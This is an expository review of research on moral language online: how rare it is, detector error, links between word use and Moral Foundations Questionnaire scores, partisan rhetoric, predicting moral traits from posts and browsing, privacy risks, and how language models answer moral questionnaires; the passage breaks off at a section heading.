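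Moral language was even rarer on Facebook. A classifier trained on the Twitter corpus and 6,983 labelled Facebook posts detected it in 2.2 percent of 111,886 posts. The people who wrote them had signed up through YourMorals.org, so they were probably more interested in morality than most people.

The estimates and the recordings differ partly because they count different units. Some of the questions asked how many conversations "touch on" morality. A single remark is enough for a conversation to count, but it would appear in only one of that conversation's recorded snippets. If 3.9 percent of snippets were moral and these were scattered at random, about 21 percent of conversations lasting six snippets would contain at least one. This can't be the whole explanation, because people still answered 17.9 percent when asked what their conversations were *about*. The researchers suggest that moral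 episodes come to mind easily, and that people may also count things they wanted to say but didn't.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The recordings came from convenience samples, including breast cancer patients, recently separated adults and people taking a meditation course. Annotators agreed only moderately on which Facebook posts were moral, and the classifier could have missed many. But even if it found only half of them and labeled no other posts as moral, the true share would be just 4.4 percent.

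Moral language is so rare that it is hard to infer anything about a particular person from it. The Facebook users had about 31 posts each, and only 2.2 percent of posts were moral, so the average user had fewer than one moral post. Care and Fairness made up nearly four-fifths of the moral content, which leaves roughly one post about Loyalty, Authority or Purity for every seven people. Most users had no posts about these three foundations, and we can infer almost nothing from that about how much they value them.

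People can also have moral thoughts without voicing them. An earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues questioned people repeatedly over several days, and 28.9 percent of the episodes participants reported involved something moral or immoral that they had done, experienced, seen or heard about. The repeated questions may have made people look for such episodes, but they probably still notice more than they talk about.

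### False alarms when moral posts are rare

Detectors are also less reliable because moral language is rare. Suppose 220 of 10,000 posts (2.2 percent) are moral, and a detector has a sensitivity (recall) of 90 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning it correctly leaves 90 percent of the non-moral posts unflagged. It finds 198 of the 220 moral posts, but it also flags 978 of the 9,780 non-moral ones. Only 198 of the 1,176 posts it flags, about 17 percent, are moral.

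A specificity of 90 percent is realistic, because human annotators in Skorski and Landowska's comparison wrongly marked a foundation in 10 percent of the texts that lacked it. With a specificity of 99 percent, the detector would raise only 98 false alarms, and about two-thirds of its positive results would be correct.

False alarms also distort comparisons between groups. If a share p of a group's posts are moral, the first detector flags this share of them:

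share flagged = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the detector flags 11.8 percent of posts in a group where 2.2 percent are moral, and 13.5 percent in a group where 4.4 percent are. The second group has twice as much moral language but appears to have only 15 percent more. If the first group often discusses lawsuits and hospitals, the false-alarm rate there might be 12 percent. The detector would then flag 13.7 percent of that group's posts, and the first group would appear to use more moral language than the second. Researchers can correct for this only if they measure the detector's errors separately in each group.

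### Questionnaire scores and tweets in Japan

The most direct way to test the inference from moral language to moral traits is to compare people's words with their own questionnaire scores. Matsuo, Du and Sasahara (2021), in *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use Involving Moral*, did this for 304 Japanese Twitter users, who averaged about 4,100 tweets each. They gave the users the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and counted the moral words in their tweets with a Japanese version of the first Moral Foundations Dictionary.

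If people talk about what they value, their use of each foundation's words should correlate most strongly with their score on that foundation. The table compares those correlations with the correlations between the same words and the Fairness score.

| Words counted | Correlation with the same foundation's score | Correlation with the Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fairness | 0.22 | 0.22 |
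| Loyalty | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Authority | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Purity | 0.00 | 0.16 |

People who valued Fairness used more moral words of every kind, and the difference from other people was slightly larger for Loyalty and Authority words than for Fairness words. How often someone used Loyalty, Authority or Purity words was almost unrelated to how much they valued those foundations. Even for Fairness, the correlation was only 0.22, which leaves about 95 percent of the variance unexplained.

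Perhaps people who care about Fairness tweet more about politics, where words from every list are common. Consistent with this, people who used many Authority words also tended to use many Loyalty words (a correlation of 0.81) and Fairness words (0.77). Much of the Fairness result also came from one MFQ item, about whether someone was denied their rights.

Matsuo and colleagues put more emphasis on a trade-off between Fairness and Authority. When they used all five scores together to predict word use, high Authority scores went with fewer moral words of every kind, including Authority words. But Authority scores on their own were almost unrelated to word use. The negative link appears only in comparisons of people with similar scores on the other foundations, so it is weak evidence of how people who respect authority talk. Together, the five scores explained 8 to 11 percent of the differences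 in word use.

The instruments may partly explain the Japanese result. Some MFQ items on Purity assume Christian ideas that are less familiar in Japan, and a translated word list may miss how Japanese people express respect or disgust. *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), by an American team, reports a different pattern on Facebook. People with high Care and Purity scores used more virtue words, and people with high Authority scores used fewer vice words. Because Purity was linked to moral language in only one of the two studies, a link found on one platform or in one language may not hold elsewhere.

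### Do liberals and conservatives talk as they answer?

If words followed values, political speech should match the questionnaires, with liberals emphasising Care and Fairness and conservatives the binding foundations.

The expected differences between liberals and conservatives mostly appeared in Sterling and Jost's 11 million tweets from ordinary Americans, with Care the only exception. Liberals used more Care language than conservatives among users with little political sophistication, but less among the most sophisticated. The expected differences in Loyalty and Authority were also larger among more sophisticated users, perhaps because people who follow politics closely learn how their side talks.

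Politicians fit the pattern less well. Sterling and Jost also analysed 59,000 tweets from 388 members of Congress. Liberals used more Care and Fairness words and conservatives more Authority words, as expected, but liberals also used more Loyalty and Purity words. Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, scored 687,360 congressional tweets from 2016 to early 2018 by their closeness to seed words, and found that Democrats used more language of all five foundations. In 2.6 million congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017, however, the only overall party differences were that Democrats used more language about the virtues of Care and Fairness. The newest study, *Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026), found no meaningful difference between the parties in the kinds of moral language used in nearly 1.6 million posts by members of Congress from 2019 to 2023.

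The table shows which side used more language of each foundation.

| Evidence | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical questionnaire result | Left | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Sterling and Jost, ordinary users | Mixed | Left | Right | Right | Right |
| Sterling and Jost, Congress on Twitter | Left | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| Wang and Inbar, Congress on Twitter | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
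| Wang and Inbar, speeches in Congress | Left, virtue only | Left, virtue only | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| *Similar moral values, different agendas* | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

When politicians differ in their use of Care and Fairness language, the difference is usually in the direction the questionnaires suggest, but for the binding foundations it is often reversed or absent.

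In 2020, Jeremy Frimer, who led the work on MFD 2.0, repeated the 2009 sermon study and extended it to other kinds of text. According to Matsuo and colleagues, he found partisan differences only in religious settings, and those were small. Wang and Inbar add that his results for political texts, such as party platforms and State of the Union addresses, depended on which dictionary he used. Liberals and conservatives may therefore differ less in their moral vocabulary than the 2009 study suggested.

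Some studies of campaigns find the expected pattern. *Mapping moral language on US presidential primary campaigns reveals rhetorical networks* (Hackenburg, Brady and Tsakiris, 2023) analysed 139,412 tweets by 39 candidates in the 2016 and 2020 primaries. Democrats emphasised caring and just treatment of individuals, and Republicans emphasised loyalty and respect for hierarchy. *From Barack Obama to Donald Trump*, a study of party convention speeches from 2008 to 2020, found that Republicans appealed to Authority more than Democrats did, and that Democrats appealed mostly to Care. In primaries and at conventions, candidates speak mainly to their own side, which may explain why their language is more like that side's questionnaire answers.

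Outside the United States, the differences may be smaller. *Moral rhetoric in discrete choice models* finds that tweets by members of different party groups in the European Parliament had much the same overall mix of moral language.

### Events and audiences

Tweets by members of Congress provide good evidence that circumstances change moral language. After Donald Trump won the presidency on November 8, 2016, Democrats used more moral language for every foundation. The increases ranged from 0.17 to 0.45 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.22 for Republicans. Wang and Inbar found a sudden jump among Democrats at the election itself for nearly every kind of moral language. Hundreds of politicians are unlikely to have acquired new values overnight, especially as MFQ scores are fairly stable over several weeks, so the Democrats were probably responding to new things they objected to.

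Losing power seems to affect both parties' moral language in a similar way. In the speeches from 1981 to 2017, members used more of most kinds of moral language when their party was in the minority in their chamber. The main exception was the virtue of Authority, which the majority invoked more, perhaps because people in charge have more reason to ask for respect. A researcher who collected speeches from only one period could easily mistake the effect of being in opposition for a lasting difference between the parties.

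Moral language can also depend on the audience. *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric* (Kraft and Klemmensen, 2023) describes work by the economist Benjamin Enke, who combined surveys of more than 200,000 Americans with politicians' speeches and campaign documents. Members of Congress tended to use moral language that matched their constituents' values. In presidential campaigns, differences between the parties faded after the primaries, when candidates began addressing the whole country. A politician's words may therefore reflect the voters' values more than the politician's own.

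Ordinary people also adapt to their audience. In *Moralizing partisanship when surrounded by copartisans versus in mixed company*, Mamakos, Charlesworth and Finkel (2025) compared what more than a million Reddit users wrote in forums dominated by their own political side with what the same users wrote in non-political forums, such as those about music or parenting. From the comments, they calculated how strongly each word was associated with the left or right, and with being moral or immoral. A strong correlation between the two associations means that users wrote about one side as good and the other as bad.

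In the partisan forums, where users were among allies, the correlation was 0.40 for right-wing users and 0.24 for left-wing users. In the politically mixed parenting forums, it fell to 0.12 for right-wing users but was nearly unchanged at 0.25 for left-wing users. The left would therefore appear to moralise politics more if only the parenting forums were sampled, and the right would if only the partisan forums were.

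Mamakos and colleagues suggest that right-wing users may censor themselves in mixed company or follow each forum's norms more closely. Alternatively, the measure may have worked badly in mixed company. The words that right-wing users supposedly associated with the left there included "zoo", "hostel" and "waterloo", which have no obvious connection with politics, and a noisy measure of partisanship would lower the correlation by itself. The study also measured how strongly people moralise party politics in general, so it cannot show whether they switch from one foundation to another.

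Dolan (2026), in the PsyPost news article *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, reports on an experiment in which liberals were less willing to share messages for causes they supported when the messages appealed to values associated with conservatives. If people avoid such language because of how it would make them look, that partly explains the lack of Loyalty or Purity words in a liberal's posts.

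### The same words for different purposes

Political opponents often use the same moral words. Kraft and Klemmensen counted the words from MFD 2.0 in 349 American and British political speeches and did not find the systematic party differences that the theory predicts. They then removed the moral word from each sentence, turned the rest of the sentence into a vector, and checked whether politicians from the same party used a foundation's words in more similar contexts than politicians from different parties did. The parties differed most clearly in how they talked about Fairness in Britain and Loyalty in the United States, though the American evidence was weak.

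One of their examples comes from the 2016 presidential debates. Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump both called for others to pay their "fair share", but Clinton meant wealthy taxpayers and Trump meant America's NATO allies. A word count would treat the two demands as the same, and with MFD 2.0 it would count "share" towards Care rather than Fairness.

Kraft and Klemmensen conclude that politicians compete over what moral values mean. But their method compares the words around moral terms, so it can't easily distinguish politicians who have different ideas of fairness from politicians who are discussing different topics. Clinton and Trump might have agreed that everyone who benefits from something should help pay for it, and disagreed only about who wasn't doing so.

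The congressional posts in *Similar moral values, different agendas* show the same problem on a larger scale. Republicans used the language of care and harm to attack Democrats' economic policies, while Democrats used it to attack Trump's immigration policies. The two parties used equal amounts of Care language, so measuring the amount alone would miss their disagreement about whose suffering deserved attention.

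People can also use a moral word without endorsing the value, and not only in irony or quotation. A politician may appeal to loyalty just because a poll suggests it will work.

### From groups to individuals

Despite these problems, researchers can draw some conclusions about how groups talk. If a detector makes similar errors on two groups, researchers can say that one group used more Care language than the other on a particular platform and in a particular period. They can also say which issues each group moralised, and how the same people's language changed after an event.

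Conclusions about a group's values need evidence besides its language, such as questionnaire scores. For ordinary American Twitter users, language and questionnaire scores agree on every foundation except Care, so it is reasonable to think that the average differences in their language partly reflected average differences in values. This reasoning fails for members of Congress, whose own questionnaire scores are unknown. Democrats' heavier use of Authority language in 2016–2018 does not show that they respected authority more than Republicans did. The existing questionnaire results can't show which party's legislators respected authority more, because they come from the public.

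A real difference between groups is a poor guide to individuals because the groups overlap. The largest party difference in the tweets Wang and Inbar analyzed was 0.39 standard deviations, for the vice of Fairness. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random day's tweets by a Democrat would outscore a random day's tweets by a Republican about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the parties did not differ. More tweets from each person would make it easier to guess their party, but party is only loosely related to values. A difference of 0.39 standard deviations between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between language and party. In Castilla-Estévez's review, the average correlation between political identity and Fairness was 0.24, ignoring its sign. If language were related to the Fairness trait only through party, the correlation between language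 and the trait would be 0.19 × 0.24, or about 0.05, and language would explain about 0.2 percent of the variation in the trait between people.

Moral language can also track a trait across group averages without tracking it among the people within each group. For example, people in a religious town might value Purity more than people in the next town do, and everyone there might say "God bless" out of habit. A count of religious words would correctly rank the two towns on Purity. Within the religious town, however, the people who say "God bless" most often may just be the ones who talk to the most neighbours, in which case their word counts would not show who values Purity most.

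Human readers also tend to mistake moral language for moral traits. For *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants across the political spectrum knew which side scored higher on each foundation, but exaggerated the differences. Someone who reads a single post about respecting the police and pictures a conservative who scores high on Authority is probably making the same error.

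## Predicting a person's moral traits from their online record

Software can learn to guess someone's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) without any theory of which words are moral. It learns from the posts or browsing histories of many people who have also filled in the questionnaire, using anything in those records that goes with high or low scores. This can include evidence that a moral dictionary leaves out, such as frequent mentions of choir practice or a habit of reading a particular news site. The two main studies of this kind found that online records contain information about moral traits, but not much about any one person.

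### How the method works

Researchers ask volunteers for their MFQ answers and access to their online records. They turn each record into numbers, such as how often the person uses each word or visits each website, and a program then works out a formula that links these numbers to the scores. A very simple, invented formula might be:

predicted Purity = 12 + 2 × (religious words per 100) − 1 × (swear words per 100)

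Someone who uses 1.5 religious words and 0.5 swear words per 100 would get a predicted score of 14.5. Real formulas can have thousands of terms.

With so many terms, some will match the scores by coincidence. If the only three volunteers who mention badgers happen to score high on Purity, the program will treat "badger" as a sign of Purity. Researchers therefore test the program on people whose records and answers were not used to train it. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the volunteers into five groups, train the program on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each group has been the test group once. They have to keep all of a test volunteer's posts out of the training data, because a program trained on some of them might simply recognise the writer.

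Cross-validation shows how well the program works on new people from the same pool of volunteers. The program could still fail in another country, or a few years later when people have moved to other websites.

### Facebook posts

Kennedy and colleagues tested two assumptions behind the use of moral dictionaries. The first is that people who use a foundation's words care about that foundation, and the second is that moral concerns show up only in moral words. 2,691 English-speaking volunteers supplied 107,798 Facebook posts, about 40 each, all written before the middle of 2020. The team compared dictionary counts with methods that used all kinds of language.

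Kennedy and colleagues report that when the programs were tested on people whose data was not used to train them, R² ranged from 0.04 for Fairness to 0.21 for Purity. Explicitly moral words were poor predictors by themselves. This is unsurprising, since *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* found that very few Facebook posts contain moral language. Most of the useful information must have come from posts without it.

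Kennedy and colleagues found that people who scored high on Purity shared more religious and spiritual content, while those who scored high on Fairness were only slightly more likely to post about social justice and equality. High scores on Care, Loyalty and Authority were associated with a much less distinctive mixture of words about social life. A later analysis of Facebook posts, described below, found that people with high Loyalty scores used more words about family, though the correlation was only 0.11.

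### A month of browsing

Kalimeri and colleagues used records of web browsing and app use instead of text. In 2015, a marketing company recruited 7,633 Americans who roughly matched the national population in gender, age, education and income. For one month, 5,008 of them let the researchers log the websites they visited on a computer, and the other 2,625 let them log the websites and apps they used on their phones. The logs recorded only each site's domain name, so the researchers could see that someone had visited Wikipedia but not which article they read.

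The researchers split people into "High" and "Low" groups at the median score for each foundation and trained a random forest to predict which group a person belonged to. A random forest combines many decision trees, here between 150 and 600. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they visited a certain news site more than five times. Because each tree is trained on a different random sample of people and uses only some of the sites at each step, their errors differ, and their combined prediction is usually more accurate than a single tree's.

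The table compares the results for moral traits with those for other characteristics. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Moral trait | AUROC | Other characteristic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.67 | Gender | 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.66 | Ethnicity | 0.74 |
| Loyalty | 0.63 | Having children | 0.72 |
| Care | 0.62 | Age group | 0.71 |
| Fairness | 0.58 | Democrat or Republican | 0.70 |

The most predictive sites and apps were easy to interpret. Bible apps and Fox News predicted high Purity, an animal rescue site predicted high Care, and the *Huffington Post* and the progressive site ThinkProgress predicted low Authority. Visits to change.org, which hosts petitions, were associated with concern for equality and other people's suffering.

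Collecting more browsing history would probably not have helped much. Among the most active computer users, the predictions stopped improving noticeably once the program had each person's 40 or so most-visited sites. Page content might have added more, since domain names reveal so little. The volunteers also knew someone was recording their browsing, so they may have avoided some sites that month.

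Both studies predate ChatGPT, and newer software might predict moral traits more accurately from the same records. In both studies, Purity was the easiest foundation to predict and Fairness the hardest, whether the data came from posts or browsing.

The results for Fairness may be poor because its scale mixes equality with proportionality, so people with the same score may post about quite different things. If so, the two separate scales of the MFQ-2 should be easier to predict. Low reliability seems a less likely explanation, because in the browsing study the Fairness scale had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.74, while the Loyalty and Authority scales had 0.73 and were both easier to predict.

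The ranking differed among the Japanese Twitter users studied by Matsuo and colleagues, whose language was linked more closely to Fairness than to Purity. However, that study counted only dictionary words, so it would have missed most of what made Purity predictable on Facebook.

### What the accuracy means for one person

Readers could take an R² of 0.21 as a fair success or a near failure. Suppose Purity scores in some population average 13 out of 30, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) of 6. Without any information about a person, the best guess for their score is 13, and if the scores follow a bell curve, there is about a two-thirds chance that their score is between 7 and 19.

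Now suppose that a program with an R² of 0.21 reads her posts and predicts 16. The typical error of its predictions is

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − R²)

which is 6 × √0.79, or 5.3 points. Her real score therefore has a two-thirds chance of being between about 11 and 21, a range nearly as wide as before. There is still a 29 percent chance that she is below average on Purity.

The next table expresses the highest and lowest results from the Facebook study in several ways. All but the first two rows assume that scores and predictions follow bell curves.

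| | Purity (R² = 0.21) | Fairness (R² = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and real scores (√R²) | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Typical error, compared with guessing the average for everyone | 89% | 98% |
| People placed on the correct side of the median (chance is 50%) | 65% | 56% |
| People in the predicted top tenth who are really in the top tenth (chance is 10%) | 30% | 17% |

The last row shows why a prediction can be poor for individuals but still useful to someone who deals with large numbers of people. An organisation that wanted to reach people who care intensely about Purity could find three times as many by choosing the people with the top tenth of predicted scores as by choosing the same number at random, although seven out of ten of those chosen would still not belong to that group.

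To compare these figures with the browsing study, one has to account for its median split. If r is the correlation between predictions and scores, and both follow bell curves, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

with the angle in radians. Correlations of 0.46 and 0.20 give AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.59, close to the browsing study's 0.67 for Purity and 0.58 for Fairness. Forty Facebook posts and a month of domain names were therefore about equally informative, even though one kind of record consists of a person's own words and the other contains none of them.

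The median split also discards information from the questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, the two classes account for only about 64 percent (2/π) of the variation in them. Random error in the questionnaire also puts some people in the wrong class. If that error is typically 2.4 points, as it would be with a reliability of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 6, someone whose true score is one point above the median has about a one-in-three chance of being labelled Low. A classifier that correctly predicted High for someone mislabelled this way would be marked wrong.

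### Moral traits or religion, politics and gender

A program can predict Purity by detecting religion instead, and removing religious words from the posts may not prevent this. In *The Language of Religious Affiliation*, Yaden, Eichstaedt and colleagues studied 12,815 British and American Facebook users who had stated their religious affiliation, and found that religious people also expressed more positive emotion.

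Gender could have a similar effect on predictions of Care. Suppose that women make up 60 percent of the High class and 40 percent of the Low class, and that a program detects only gender, with the AUROC of 0.90 that Kalimeri and colleagues achieved. If we pick a random High person and a random Low person, the chance that the High one is a woman and the Low one a man is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The reverse has a probability of 0.16, and the two have the same gender in the remaining 0.48 of cases. The program's AUROC for Care would be

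0.36 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.58

The real result for Care was 0.62, so a moderate gender difference could account for most of the program's apparent success at detecting compassion. The 60 and 40 percent figures are invented, but a researcher could easily find the real shares in the data.

Politics explains Purity less completely. In Castilla-Estévez's review, right-wing identity and Purity had an average correlation of 0.36. At that correlation, about 62 percent of High people and 38 percent of Low people would be right-leaning. The browsing data separated Democrats from Republicans with an AUROC of 0.70. By the same calculation, a program that detected only party would reach an AUROC of about 0.55 for Purity, well below the actual 0.67. Something besides party must have contributed, though it could have been religion or age. Age was fairly easy to detect from browsing, and older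 people scored higher on Authority in Matsuo and colleagues' Japanese sample.

None of the main results shows how much an online record adds to predictions based on these characteristics. Kalimeri and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each one and did not check whether browsing still predicted Purity among people of the same party and age. They did not record religion, so they could not have checked for it. The R² values from Facebook do not show this either, because they measure how well language predicts moral traits on its own. Until researchers compare people of the same religion, politics, age and gender, it is safest to say that these programs predict questionnaire scores, not that they detect moral concern.

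The distinction matters less to an advertiser, who may not care why a prediction works. But advertisers often know people's politics already. If they guessed that everyone right of centre was above the median on Purity and everyone left of centre was below it, they would be correct about 62 percent of the time, given the correlation of 0.36 between politics and Purity. Predictions from the Facebook posts were correct 65 percent of the time. For someone who knows a person's politics, reading 40 of their posts may therefore improve the guess only slightly.

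### Posts rewritten by a language model

Many people now ask chatbots to polish their writing, which could remove some of the evidence that trait-prediction programs rely on. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using several collections of texts by people whose traits were known. For moral traits, they reused Facebook posts by people who had answered the MFQ.

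They trained classifiers on the original texts to tell high scorers from low scorers. Then they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase them or correct the grammar, and ran the same classifiers on the new versions. The meaning hardly changed, judging by a standard measure of text similarity. The table shows how the classifiers' average F1 scores changed for moral and other traits. The last column shows the share of the classifiers' advantage over random guessing that the rewriting removed.

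| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

Rewriting lowered the classifiers' score for predicting moral traits from 0.640 to 0.578. Random guessing would score 0.521, so the classifiers lost about half of their advantage over it.

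On rewritten text, the classifiers also more often overestimated authors' moral concerns relative to their questionnaire answers, and they tended to label Republicans as Democrats. A researcher comparing posts from 2019 and 2026 might therefore mistake the effect of chatbot use for people becoming more moral.

Some evidence of moral traits remained after the rewriting. The correlation between Purity scores and religious words was 0.21 both before and after, presumably because a rephrased post about church still mentions church. The correlation between Loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Sourati and colleagues count it among the links that disappeared because it was no longer statistically significant, but the drop is too small to show that rewriting erased the link. The classifiers' lower F1 scores are better evidence that rewriting removed information about moral traits.

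These results probably overstate the effect on real posts in one respect, since the models rewrote every text completely, while most people edit only some of what they post. The rewriting models are also old. A classifier trained on polished posts might recover part of its accuracy by learning to use the evidence that remains in them.

### Language models as judges of people

A researcher could give someone's posts to a large language model and ask it to fill in the MFQ as that person would, instead of training a classifier on data from thousands of volunteers. The best evidence on how well this might work comes from studies of personality and mental health, so it bears only indirectly on moral traits.

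In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models the transcripts of interviews with 518 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The models estimated each person's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire and overall scores on five personality traits. The highest correlation with a real answer was 0.27, for an item about being lazy. Among the five traits, only conscientiousness exceeded 0.15, reaching 0.25. By comparison, Kalimeri and colleagues cite an earlier study that predicted the same five traits from people's Facebook "likes", with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43.

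The comparison is a little unfair to the language models. The program that used Facebook likes had learned from other people's questionnaire answers, while the language models received no examples. A scale with only two items per trait also contains a lot of random error, and newer models may do better than the ones tested. Still, consistent answers on such a test don't show that a model is accurate. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the task with the same model, it gave nearly the same scores for most items each time, even though its judgements were inaccurate.

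A newer study, *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026), used far more text, about 2.4 million private Instagram messages donated by 80 adolescents from a study of depression and suicide risk. It tested how well ten language models could predict the adolescents' answers to questionnaires on topics such as online discrimination, sleep and social support. The models did better on experiences that leave visible traces, such as being treated badly by other teenagers, than on how the adolescents felt about their lives. They often inferred from supportive messages that someone felt supported, even when that person had reported otherwise.

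The MFQ presents a similar difficulty. Messages may show that a girl sat up all night comforting a friend, but on the questionnaire she rates how much suffering matters when she decides whether something is right or wrong. She might have comforted her friend out of affection and care no more than average about the suffering of strangers.

Ding and colleagues also found that predictions could be close to people's real scores and still fail to tell people apart. Suppose four people score 11, 12, 14 and 15 on Purity. A model that predicts 13 for all of them is never off by more than two points, but its predictions don't distinguish between them, and its R² is 0. Reporting only that the predictions were "within two points on average" would hide this.

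### Privacy and consent

The volunteers in both main studies agreed to share their data, and those in the browsing study were paid. But someone can apply a program trained on a few thousand volunteers to millions of people who have never heard of the MFQ, and the volunteers' consent does not protect those people.

Kalimeri and colleagues point out that any internet provider, mobile phone company or app maker can collect the kind of data they used. They stored only domain names to protect their participants, but could still identify gender with an AUROC of 0.90 and ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.74. At present, records like these threaten the privacy of such basic facts more than the privacy of people's moral values. But a program trained to predict Purity could also expose someone's religion if it relies on religious sites and words, and in some places that could put people in danger.

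Inaccurate predictions can cause harm too. If an employer used the Facebook method to screen out applicants with low Purity scores, the method would place about 35 percent of people on the wrong side of the median, and they would have no way to know or object. For Fairness, the figure would be 44 percent. These error rates are far too high for decisions about individuals, even if employers were entitled to judge people's moral values.

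### Targeted persuasion

Persuasion is a more plausible use, since it can work even when many predictions are wrong. The idea became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their informed consent. Zhu and colleagues cite it as an example of the dangers of predicting personality from online behaviour. Moral traits might seem an even better target, because political arguments were more successful when they appealed to the audience's own moral concerns in experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, which Kennedy and colleagues mention.

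A hypothetical example illustrates how much the predictions could help a campaign. The campaign sends one of two messages to each of a million people. One message appeals to Purity and the other does not. Each persuades 6 percent of the people it suits and 4 percent of everyone else.

| How the campaign chooses the message | People who get the right one | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50,000 |
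| From their politics | 62% | 52,400 |
| From their Facebook posts | 65% | 53,000 |

By using the posts, the campaign would win 3,000 more people than by choosing at random, which could decide a close election. But it would win 2,400 of them by using politics alone, so analysing everyone's posts would add only about 600. If the messages appealed to Fairness instead, using the posts would win about 1,300 more people than choosing at random. These figures depend entirely on how much better a matching message works. A program that combined posts with politics, religion and age would do somewhat better than one that used any of them alone.

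A platform may not need to estimate anyone's moral traits to exploit moral language. *Less Is Moral* applied its classifier to tweets about COVID-19 to predict which authors people would endorse. Authors' moral language predicted endorsement with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for retweeters' moral language. People also tended to endorse authors whose moral language resembled their own, especially for Loyalty, where the correlation was 0.46. Shared topics could account for some of this, since people who tweet about lockdowns probably retweet others who do. But a company that wants its posts to spread can use such a pattern whatever its cause, without giving anyone a questionnaire.

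## Whose moral values a language model's answers resemble

Researchers have also given moral questionnaires to language models and compared the answers with those of liberals, conservatives and people in dozens of countries. In most recent studies, the models' answers put more weight on Care and Fairness than people's do, and are closer to the answers of Westerners than to those of other people. But which group a model seems to resemble depends on the prompt, the people in the comparison and how researchers measure the difference.

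### Measuring the resemblance

Researchers usually give the model each item in a separate conversation and tell it to reply only with a number. Because the answers can vary, they repeat each item, typically 5 to 50 times, and average the results into a moral profile. They then calculate how far this profile is from the average profile of each group of people.

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two profiles' scores. Another is cosine similarity, calculated after subtracting each profile's average from its scores so that only the relative priorities count. The table shows both measures for invented profiles scored from 1 to 5.

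| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance from model | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | | |
| Country A | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Country B | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.47 | −0.85 |
| Students in Country B | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The model is closer to Country B than to Country A by distance, even though people in Country B rank the binding foundations above Care and Fairness and the model does the reverse. It matches Country A perfectly by similarity, because its scores are exactly one point higher than Country A's on every foundation. If the extra point only reflects a tendency to agree with statements, Country A is the better match. The result also depends on the sample, since a researcher who had surveyed only students in Country B would have found a close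 match on both measures.

Andersen and Dichas, who compared models with 1,282 Norwegians, used a third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how people's scores vary together. For two foundations with a correlation of r, where z₁ and z₂ are the model's differences from the human average in standard deviations, the squared distance is

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Loyalty and Authority correlated at 0.67 among the Norwegians. A model that scored one standard deviation above average on both would have a d² of 1.2. If it scored one above average on Loyalty and one below on Authority, d² would be 6.1, because few people combine high Loyalty with low Authority. The Euclidean distance would be the same in both cases.

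Studies of this kind test three different things. Some test a model's default answers, given when the prompt mentions no group. Others test how well it imitates a member of a group, for example after the instruction "You are from China". A few test how well it estimates the average person's answers in a country. Success at one task doesn't imply success at another. For example, a model can imitate a member of a group convincingly even if its default answers differ from the group's and it misjudges how common the group's views are.

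### Early studies

In one of the first comparisons, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM (*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2023). According to Zangari and colleagues, the larger GPT-3 models by default answered more like people than the smaller ones did.

Davinci-002 adapted to political prompts, but four other models, including PaLM, did not. Davinci-002's scores moved towards those of human liberals when the prompt called it politically liberal, and towards those of conservatives when the prompt called it conservative. With the liberal prompt, its scores came closest to those of a sample of liberals in South Korea. A different set of samples could have produced a different nearest match, so this result doesn't show that the model's values are Korean.

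Pellert and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Psychometrics* that the models they tested emphasized Loyalty, Authority and Purity more than politically moderate Americans did. Most later studies have found the opposite.

### Default answers

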